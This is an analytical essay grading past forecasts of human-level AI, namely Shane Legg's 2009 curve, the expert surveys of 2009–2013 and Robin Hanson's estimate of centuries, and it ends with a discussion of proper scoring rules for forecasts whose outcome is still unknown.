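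Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared how it might help to design an AGI and also thought about the exponential growth of computing. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a biased selection. Shulman then said that Josh Tenenbaum, who studies the mind and AI at MIT, disagreed very strongly, particularly with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which Legg usually found "shaky and speculative". When Shulman asked, Legg said he hadn't had much exposure to the field.

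Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. People who study the brain with AGI in mind and believe in exponential growth are likely to expect AGI fairly soon, so it isn't surprising that they agreed with Legg. Other specialists expected it much later. In one survey of 26 contributors to a volume on converging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, the median date for an AI functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

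Legg's preference for machine learning over cognitive science has held up well, since machine learning produced most of the progress that followed. That supports his choice of field and perhaps the centre of his distribution, but it is little evidence for the width. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, it will fall inside both a window of 2018 to 2036 and one of 2015 to 2100. In his 2011 interview, Legg gave 10% to the years after 2050, which went some way towards what Shulman was asking for, though Legg didn't present it as a concession.

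Another commenter, Tim Tyler, wrote that he and Legg seemed to agree "to the year". Tyler (2008) had drawn a roughly bell-shaped, fairly wide curve with a peak around 2025 in a talk with the same title as Bostrom's paper, "How Long Before Superintelligence?" However, Tyler's curve was for superintelligence, which he defined as an agent "vastly smarter than a human in most domains". He expected it to come after human-level AI, though soon after, so his forecast was bolder than Legg's. Its peak year has passed without a superintelligence.

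Tyler also started from hardware, using Moravec's comparison of the retina with computers to estimate that supercomputers would match the brain around 2010 and desktop machines around 2020. He treated these dates as the earliest possible, because researchers didn't know how to use the computers they already had. He proposed estimating when the software would be ready by plotting machines' scores on intelligence tests over time and seeing when they reached human level.

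Legg's favourite test was the board game go. He thought mastering it might bring AI "within spitting distance" of general human ability, though he warned that a specialised program could master any single test too early. DeepMind's AlphaGo did this when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and ten years later people were still arguing about whether AI had reached human level. Tyler's agreement with Legg is weaker support than it seems, because both men relied on the same growth in computing power.

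### The predictions that came due

The writer Gwern Branwen entered Legg's prediction of 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 on PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts and checking them later. The prediction narrowly missed. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by the LINPACK benchmark Legg used, and in November 2020 the Japanese machine Fugaku led it with 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. The American machine Frontier was the first on the list to pass 10¹⁸, in May 2022.

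Legg had written "about" 10¹⁸, and he was extrapolating over a decade. Between late 2009 and late 2020, the top speed rose about 250-fold, while his figure required a nearly 600-fold rise. The speed therefore doubled about every 17 months instead of every 14. Fugaku exceeded 10¹⁸ in 2020 on a version of the benchmark that uses less precise arithmetic, which is closer to what neural networks need.

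The same distinction affects his expectation of 10²⁰ before 2030. On LINPACK it looks out of reach, because the leading machine at the end of 2024, El Capitan, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸. But an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of that time, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and by 2024 one company had put 100,000 of them in a single data centre, for a theoretical total of 10²⁰.

Legg's prediction about generative models was due by the end of 2019. The best-known language model that year, OpenAI's GPT-2, could write a few plausible paragraphs but soon became incoherent, and it could not have been used as the cortex of an AGI. GPT-3, released in 2020, could learn simple new tasks from a few examples. In 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, Legg told Patel that researchers had learnt to build models with "some degree of understanding", which he described as world models of a kind.

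In that interview he compared a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learnt, to the synapses of the cortex. He said the models still lacked something like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day, and a way to search through possibilities for a really new idea. By his account, then, researchers had built something resembling a cortex by 2023, which makes the prediction up to about four years late.

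Most of the methods he listed weren't the ones that succeeded. Deep belief networks helped revive interest in networks with many layers, but researchers later stopped using them. Researchers also found little use for liquid computation and slow feature analysis, which were also on his list. Today's language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Legg ended his list with "etc.", so he hadn't committed himself to those methods. Unlike Bostrom, he was right that neuroscientists wouldn't supply the answer.

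On the last day of 2011, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate programs had learnt to do each of these at a basic level, but nobody had combined them all in one system.

The best early candidate for the system Legg had predicted was Gato, which his own company, DeepMind, published in 2022. Gato was a neural network that had learnt about 600 tasks. It used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Some readers later accepted that Gato fulfilled Legg's prediction. One of them guessed that a laboratory could have built a qualifying system in 2019 if it had really tried.

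That guess may be right, but Legg had predicted that he would see such a system by the deadline, and he didn't. Gato also fell short of his description, because it didn't process sound and usually needed more training before it could do a new task. By 2024, Google's Gemini models could handle speech, images and text together, and in 2025 Google DeepMind adapted Gemini to control robots. So the forecast came true more than two years late if Gato counts, and about five years late if the system has to meet the whole description.

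Legg gave another, undated marker in the June 2011 interview. He said people would be "getting close" to human-level AI when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceives and transfer its understanding between them. In 2015, DeepMind published a program that learnt 49 Atari games from screen images, but it had to learn each one from scratch. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are much closer to what he described, since one model works out unfamiliar games by drawing on what it already knows. The model receives each game as a grid of coloured cells, which is simpler than a screen image. By this marker, human-level AI is probably near, though "getting close" is too vague to give a year.

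### From "roughly human level" to "minimal AGI"

Legg is partly responsible for the confusion about what AGI means. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalled suggesting the term to Ben Goertzel, who wanted to write a book about the old dream of thinking machines. Legg had meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online began using it for a kind of machine and asking when it would arrive. That use needed a definition, and Legg said it was perhaps a mistake not to have provided one. It later turned out that another researcher had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, with a meaning quite close to Legg's current one.

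Legg didn't define "roughly human level" in 2009. In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a "rather vague term" and said a machine would no doubt be better than people at some things and worse at others. By 2023 he was defining it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He kept that definition in 2025 but called it minimal AGI, to distinguish it from full AGI.

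He has also described how he would test for minimal AGI. Researchers would first give the system thousands of tasks for which they have measured typical human performance. If it did worse than a typical person on any of them, it would not be minimal AGI. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for another mental task that people can typically do and the system can't, and could examine the system's inner workings to help find one. If the team found none, Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived for most practical purposes.

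The standard doesn't require a system to compose a symphony or discover a law of physics, because a typical person can't do those things. But it is still very demanding, because a system that fails at a single ordinary task doesn't meet it, even if it can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Legg's examples of such tasks in December 2025 included learning the skills of a new job over time, counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, and judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger when one is further away.

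This makes minimal AGI harder to achieve than the human-level AI he described in 2011, which could be worse than people at some things. There is a good case that the best models of 2026 meet that older description, so Legg could have said that his most likely year, 2025, was almost exactly right. He hasn't, which is evidence that he didn't change the definition to make his forecast look better.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

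According to the same report, OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. Legg's definition requires one system to do everything, so it matters that this achievement can't be credited to Astra alone.

Legg disagreed with Huang and Brockman, saying it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Financial Times*. He didn't think Astra met even OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did, a prediction that would now apply to him if Huang and Brockman are right.

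Legg's own company, Google DeepMind, also uses the term AGI in more than one way. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the launch essay for the new institute, which has Legg as one of its three directors, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is close to what Legg calls full AGI. His 2028 date is for minimal AGI, so minimal AGI is the milestone to use when comparing his recent odds with his old ones.

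### Whether it is still the same forecast

At the end of the 2025 podcast, host Hannah Fry told Legg that he had been "incredibly consistent" in giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He confirmed that he still held that view and said, "you can see that on my blog from 2009". The 2009 post doesn't quite match that figure, because its 2028 is a mean and the fitted curve gives about a 57% chance of arrival before 2028, or 63% by the end of that year. His answer in a 2011 interview does match 50% by 2028.

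A more important difference comes from the passing of time. Someone who in 2011 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 should have lowered that figure as the years passed without it, unless new evidence pushed it back up. Similarly, if you arrive at a bus stop at nine and think there is an even chance of a bus by noon, you should think the chance is lower if you are still waiting at ten to twelve, unless you have seen the bus coming.

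The fitted curve makes it possible to calculate how far. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability of an arrival by time *t*. For someone still waiting at time *n*, the chance of an arrival by a deadline *d* is

(*F*(*d*) − *F*(*n*)) / (1 − *F*(*n*)).

In October 2023, December 2025 and September 2026, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The table compares these odds with what his earlier distribution implies at each date if AGI hasn't yet arrived. It gives two figures because "by 2028" could mean before the start or before the end of that year.

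| Date | Legg's stated odds | Old curve, before 2028 | Old curve, by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 40% | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 24% | 35% |
| September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | 16% | 28% |

In 2023, Legg's odds were still close to his old curve. By September 2026, they were two to three times as high, depending on how one reads the deadline. He had good reason not to lower them, because AI improved enormously in those three years and he was well placed to see it. But because the recent odds reflect that progress, they are a new forecast. The milestone and the date were roughly the same, but he gave much more probability to the little time that remained.

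A grader should therefore score the 2009 curve and the recent forecast separately. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, both will look good, but the 2009 curve will deserve more credit because Legg drew it 18 years earlier. If minimal AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the recent forecast's deadline will have passed, while the 2009 curve will still have 37% of its probability left.

Legg told Patel in 2023 that if the date passed without human-level AI, someone in 2029 was sure to say he had been wrong, even though he had given it only a 50% chance. That is a fair defence, because events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time.

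## Surveys of 2009 to 2013 and Hanson's estimate of centuries

Carl Shulman had asked Legg how he could be so confident when other informed people gave different dates. Between 2009 and 2013, several researchers polled such people. The typical respondent's date for an even chance of human-level AI, or something close to it, fell between 2035 and 2050, 7 to 22 years after Legg's 2028. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers about past progress instead, and their answers implied a wait of centuries.

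### The polls and their milestones

The table gives the median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance in the main polls of the period.

| Poll | Answers | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Third-grade school work | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| | | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| | | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, Oxford, 2011 | 35 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
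| Alexander Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 20 | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: philosophy of AI conference | 43 | Most human professions | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | Same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
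| All four groups | 170 | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) is the usual source for these numbers, but it lists the combined medians in the row for the most-cited authors, which makes that group look ten years more optimistic than it was.

The forecasts differ partly because they used different milestones. Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, interviewed 37 people, and Legg's 2011 answers came from one of these interviews. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he asked when AI would be "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at four technical subjects. A machine could meet this standard and still be very bad at looking after a child or judging a colleague's mood. It could also be brilliant at one of the subjects and mediocre at another, which fairly describes the models of 2026. There is a strong case that they meet the standard in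 mathematics and programming, but their failure to reinvent a recent training method is evidence against their meeting it in science.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), conducted at the Oxford conference, used a stricter definition: a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median year for a 50% chance of such a machine was 2050, 15 years later than in Kruel's interviews. The two groups of respondents also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the wording.

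In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to annoy some respondents. They asked instead about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Professions include nursing, cooking and bricklaying, so this machine needs a good robot body as well as a good mind, and AI in 2026 is nowhere near it. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the jobs that most people do. One expert replied that he or she couldn't say what a typical human was, but eventually answered the question.

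Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports another poll, taken after the AGI-11 conference, in which the 60 respondents could define AGI however they liked. Nearly half expected it before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. These answers are hard to grade without a shared definition, but they show that dates as early as Legg's were common among people trying to build AGI.

### What the AGI-09 respondents expected

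The AGI-09 poll had only 21 respondents, but it is the most useful of these surveys for checking how people thought AI would develop, because respondents predicted separate dates for four abilities. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Eight did research at companies or independent organisations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were actively working on AI.

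Respondents estimated when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), do Nobel-quality science, and surpass human level. They all agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the other three.

Some thought that AI would do Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test. One argued that to pass as a person, an AI must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another said it would need all the intelligence of a Nobel-winning machine and would also have to fake irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third saw no good reason to spend money making a computer imitate people's tendency to get bored, lose track of what they are doing and think about sex, since none of these helps with research.

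This third respondent later identified himself as the source of the remark in a blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He had assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, the brain and AI well enough to expose a machine quickly. Other respondents may have had a much easier test in mind. According to AI Impacts, when people asked which version was meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one by trickery. People who didn't ask could have answered about either.

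The medians also don't show how many respondents gave early dates. Asked separately for their best guess, nine people (42%) said AI would pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, or between 2019 and 2029. The San Diego result of 2025 falls near the middle of that window. The Slashdot contributor destinyland noted in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* that seven people expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years, and that five of the seven expected superhuman intelligence to come with it. Opinion on superhuman AI was the most divided. In his blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Nader Elhefnawy counted eleven people who expected it by the 2040s and nine who said it would never happen.

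### The order in which the abilities arrived

In the median forecasts, AI would do third-grade work first, pass the Turing test ten years later and do Nobel-quality science five years after that. AI seems to have reached these milestones in that order, but much earlier and much closer together than forecast.

| Ability | Median year for an even chance | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school work | 2030 | By 2023, in written exams |
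| Turing test | 2040 | 2025, in five-minute conversations |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Arguably 2026, in mathematics |

In 2019, Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam, excluding those with diagrams. By 2023, GPT-4 could pass exams meant for university students and lawyers, so it could easily have passed a third-grade exam.

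Passing the exam did not show that AI could solve problems as well as a third-grader. In what was probably the poll's most perceptive comment, one AGI-09 respondent had warned that better language processing might get a machine through the exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". For years after AI could pass the exam, it still failed at puzzle games that children enjoy.

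The Turing test entry in the table depends on accepting the short conversations of the San Diego test. AI has met the poll's milestone by that easy standard, but it is unsettled whether it has met the one-hour version that the organisers preferred.

The respondents who expected AI to reach the science milestone before passing the Turing test were right that a machine would have to pretend, as GPT-4.5 did in San Diego, but wrong that pretending would need special effort. Imitation came early because it took almost no extra work. Developers train language models to predict what people write, so a model learns to imitate our boredom, mistakes and slang along with everything else.

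The best evidence of Nobel-quality science by AI is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though someone could reasonably reject it because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and a mathematician worked with the AI throughout. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could be a much earlier example. Its breakthrough version dates from 2020, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for it. If AlphaFold counts, AI produced Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test, as some respondents had said it would. But people chose the problem and designed the system for it alone, so the prize-winning work was mostly theirs.

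By the table's dates, only about three years separate school exams from first-rate mathematics, compared with 15 in the median forecasts. The respondents may have assumed that a machine capable of third-grade work would, like a child, need many more years to reach advanced work, but AI companies trained their models on school textbooks and research papers at the same time.

### What they thought about money

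Goertzel and colleagues also asked how much sooner the milestones would come if AGI research received $100 billion a year. (Some questionnaires said $1 billion because of a typing error.) Most respondents thought the money would bring the milestones only a few years closer. Several feared that so much money would slow research by turning scholars into administrators. Others mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, an expensive government programme that relied on a single approach and failed. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people.

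Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, since the respondents would have received the money themselves. As forecasts, the answers have held up poorly. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and much of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from training larger models on more computing power. A defender could argue that the money was useful only because a few researchers had already found methods that improve with scale, and that a crash programme in 2009 might have spent it on something else. The respondents themselves favoured designs that combined many techniques. Among single approaches, probability theory had the most support.

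Three years later, experts still did not single out the approach that would succeed. Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents a list of research approaches and asked which might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the three things language models are mainly made from, came fourth, fifth and sixth, with 35% to 40% each. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer in detail, got 46% among the AGI conference-goers and 0% among the most-cited authors.

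### How representative the medians are

Müller and Bostrom's combined median of 2040, the most quoted number from these polls, depends heavily on one group. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median year for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge this in their abstract by writing "around 2040-2050".

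They also left out anyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% date, so including them would probably change little. But 28 people, about one in six, gave it for the 90% date, and including them would push the 90% median beyond 2075.

Response rates ranged from 65% at the AGI conferences to 10% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences that supplied two of the groups, so their members knew who was asking. Open Philanthropy considered the most-cited authors the only sample in any of these polls without obvious faults. They were mostly AI scientists, they weren't mainly AGI enthusiasts, and Müller and Bostrom had picked them by an objective rule, but only 29 of the 100 replied.

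AI Impacts gives two reasons why AGI researchers are likely to be too optimistic: people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Polls of other groups do give later dates. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

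People selected for optimism can still be right. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, the AGI conference-goers will have been closer than the most-cited authors. Optimists have also done well in recent forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected even less. The leaders of AI companies, who have an incentive to exaggerate, had been only slightly too optimistic.

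A date around 2040 is still a serious forecast for the harder milestones. Patel reports that Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,700 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast was an even chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher bar than any of the older surveys used.

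The oldest poll gave an earlier date. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. They had only a few round numbers to choose from, so the exact year means little.

### Other answers from the Oxford conference

Sandberg and Bostrom published the range of answers as well as the medians. For an even chance of human-level AI, the middle half of their respondents gave years from 2040 to 2080. The earliest year was 2030 and the latest was 3050. Two other respondents gave answers implying that it was impossible. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, it will come before every even-chance date given in the survey.

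Their questionnaire also asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the two greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, a month after the conference. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance, with answers from 30% to 90%, and Watson won. Philosophers were the most sceptical, with a median of 50%, though the differences between groups were too small to mean much. One correct lean towards the favourite is weak evidence of skill, but this was the only item in any of these polls that anyone could check within a year.

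Respondents also named milestones that would make people expect human-level AI within five years. Some chose the emulation of a mouse, a dog or a monkey, and nobody has emulated any of these. One respondent's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, and another respondent named a Turing test. A third thought adult-level AI would come within five years of a machine as intelligent as a child of seven or eight. If we accept that the San Diego test and the mathematics of November 2026 meet two of these milestones, the answers imply human-level AI by 2030 or 2031.

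Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median respondent put the chance at 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The AGI conference-goers put the thirty-year chance at 90%, and the most-cited authors put it at 50%.

The polls drew on overlapping groups, so their similar medians are not independent confirmations of a date around 2040 or 2050. *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, the LessWrong post announcing the Oxford results, suggested that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". One reader compared the exercise to asking the Montgolfier brothers, the balloon pioneers, when someone would land on the moon. They were experts on what people had done so far, but they didn't know what a moon landing would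 require.

### Hanson's question about the past twenty years

Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking researchers only about what they had seen. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012, he went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI, and what he heard there made him think about how far the field had come in the meantime. He asked researchers how far a subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a fraction of the distance from where it started to human level.

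In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the work on probability that he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at a conference he attended, who had been in the field for twenty years, roughly agreed. He concluded that, at that pace, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and might take "a great many centuries".

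The sum behind this is short. If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps going at the same speed, the time left is

20 × (1 − *f*) / *f* years.

If AI research covered 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace, or 380 if it covered only 5%. Counting from 2012, AI would reach human level between 2192 and 2392. Adding the twenty years already gone gives the usual range of 200 to 400 years. "At least a century" was therefore cautious. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave the full two to four centuries as the time for only half of the subfields to reach human level, and he expected a broadly capable AI to take even longer.

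Over the next five years, Hanson asked more researchers the question as he met them, and added their answers to the post. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan said 10% for representing knowledge, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

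### Why steady progress matters so much

Hanson's formula works only if the speed stays the same. Suppose instead that it was steady until 2012 and then began to double every *D* years. The remaining wait *t* satisfies

2^(*t*/*D*) = 1 + 20 × ln 2 × (1 − *f*) / (*f* × *D*).

The table shows the year in which a subfield would then reach human level.

| Speed of progress after 2012 | If 5% done by 2012 | If 10% done by 2012 |
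|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2392 | 2192 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 2088 | 2069 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 2060 | 2050 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 2041 | 2035 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2026 | 2024 |

The researchers' answers are compatible with almost any date for human-level AI, depending on how the rate of progress changes. If the rate doubles every ten years, their answers agree with the other polls, but if it doubles every two years, they imply the mid-2020s.

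Signs of a change appeared quite soon. In the autumn of 2012, within weeks of Hanson's post, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers switched to similar methods. In AI Impacts' table of Hanson's responses, the *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, nobody who answered in 2012 reported any acceleration, but four people did between 2014 and 2016. David Kelley, who worked on big data, had noticed it only in the past two or three years. Henry Kautz, in language, and Jeff Legault, in robotics, both placed it in the past five years. Two other researchers thought their fields had slowed down.

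At the 2012 conference, Hanson was most impressed by a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges considered 27% of its sentences true, and only 8% described something important in the video. He called this "actually pretty impressive", which it was, given the difficulty of the problem. Current models can describe a video in fluent paragraphs and answer questions about it. If progress had continued at a steady 5 or 10% every twenty years, they would be only a few per cent closer to human level than that program.

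Four centuries of steady progress is also hard to reconcile with the growth in computing behind the earlier progress. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years between 1992 and 2012, it grew about a thousandfold while a typical subfield covered 5% of the distance to human-level ability. Covering the rest would take 19 more such steps and, at a thousandfold each, 10⁵⁷ times as much computing as researchers had in 2012. The human brain uses vastly less than that. So either the later steps need smaller increases in computing than the earlier ones did, or progress depends much less on computing than it seems to.

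### Hanson's defence

Hanson's main argument is that people judge the past better than the future. He took what psychologists call the outside view, extrapolating from similar cases instead of imagining how this one will unfold. A dam designer might know how long dams usually take and still be too optimistic about the next one. AI Impacts agreed that this approach had an advantage, since AI researchers have spent years watching progress in their subfields but have no special training in predicting when inventions will arrive. But researchers may also know things about the field that don't fit into a percentage. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raises the possibility that the distance to human level is so hard to judge that the percentages mean nothing.

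In 2016, AI Impacts asked a much larger group of machine learning researchers nearly the same question. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's calculation to both sets of answers. The answers Hanson collected implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which is the wait that an answer of 5% given in 2012 gives. The 107 usable answers from 2016 implied 36 years, and two thirds of the respondents said progress was speeding up.

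Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. That restriction made a big difference, as AI Impacts' breakdown of the 2016 answers by experience shows.

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Newcomers may exaggerate the importance of what they have worked on, in which case Hanson was right to prefer the veterans. Or most of the progress may have been recent, so that veterans were averaging a few fast years with many slow ones. The reports of acceleration favour the second explanation, and so does later progress. Eight people are also a very small sample, and even their answers implied less than half the wait that those of Hanson's respondents did.

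Hanson's sample has another weakness, which surveying more people wouldn't have fixed. Each researcher judged one subfield, and Hanson sensibly asked them to judge it as they would have defined it twenty years before, so that they couldn't pick out whatever had gone well. But the largest advance came from outside those boundaries, when companies trained one kind of model that improved translation, question answering, programming and image description together. A specialist in any one of these subjects in 2012 had no reason to expect this, and combining the specialists' answers couldn't reveal it.

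Hanson still held his position in September 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. He argued that if progress doesn't come in large jumps and nobody knows how much work remains, there is no good reason to think human-level AI is five years away. He also distrusted researchers who said fifty years, because they gave different dates when someone rephrased the question. The 2016 survey supports him here. Its median was 2056 when AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task, but at least 2106 when it asked about machines that could do every occupation, although the two should mean nearly the same thing.

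His point about rephrasing is a good reason to distrust precise dates from any survey, but it doesn't support an estimate of several centuries. His comparison with earlier booms turned out to be wrong. The first of those booms ended when the methods stopped improving, but the one he described in 2019 led to GPT-3 the following year and, by 2026, to models that could work on hard mathematics for weeks.

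Hanson's forecast was conditional on "current rates of progress", which didn't last. His statement was therefore not strictly false, but it depended entirely on those rates continuing, and he had offered the estimate as a guide to how long people really had. In a later article for The Blaze, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson guessed that brain emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. Nobody has yet emulated even a mouse's brain, while people already argue about whether language models have reached human level.

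## Scoring the distributions before the arrival date is known

Hanson gave no probabilities with his forecast of "centuries", so graders can't score it until human-level AI arrives. Legg and the survey respondents spread probability over many years, so graders can start scoring their forecasts now. If human-level AI arrived in 2026, Legg's distribution scores best. If it hasn't arrived, the surveys score slightly better than Legg so far, and their final scores will also be better if it takes until the late 2030s.

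### How to score a date once it is known

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The obvious rule awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the right year. It isn't proper, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of the year they think most likely. Taggart, Loveday and Louis showed this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) by simulating 10,000 products that eventually fail. A forecaster who consistently expected failures too early outscored one who had the same information and the right probabilities.

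The log score avoids this problem. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the year in which the event happened, the penalty is

−ln *p*.

Under the log score, a forecast's penalty is 0.69 if it gave the actual arrival year a 50% chance, 2.3 if it gave 10% and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Halving the probability always adds 0.69. The penalty is infinite if the forecast gave that year no chance, so the log score is no use for forecasts that name a single year.

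It also gives no credit for near misses. Suppose the event happens in 2028. Someone who had put everything on 2029 gets the same infinite penalty as someone who had put everything on 2090. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. Let *F*(*s*) be the probability the forecaster gave to an arrival by time *s*, and let *H*(*s*) be 0 before the real arrival and 1 after it. Then

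CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *H*(*s*))² d*s*.

The CRPS is measured in years, and lower is better. If a forecast names one date with certainty, its CRPS is the number of years by which it missed. If a forecast splits its probability equally between 2030 and 2040 and the event comes in 2030, its cumulative probability is off by one half for ten years, so the score is (½)² × 10 = 2.5 years.

### Scoring while the event is still to come

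Taggart and his co-authors work for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which forecasts when rivers will flood. In over 81% of the forecasts they studied, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level during the seven days covered. They couldn't ignore those cases, so they needed a way to score a forecast when the flood hadn't happened by the end of that period.

The solution is to treat every date after the cut-off as a single outcome, "later". If nothing has happened by the cut-off *c*, the log penalty is

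−ln(1 − *F*(*c*)),

which depends only on how much probability the forecaster left for later. The same formula appears in work on medical studies that end before every patient has had the event in question. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, apply the cut-off to the forecast as well as to the data, then score what remains.

They also assume that the cut-off is unrelated to when the event will happen, given what the forecaster already knew. This assumption is easy to violate with AI, since people tend to look up old forecasts when human-level AI seems close. Grading the forecasts at the end of every year would avoid the problem.

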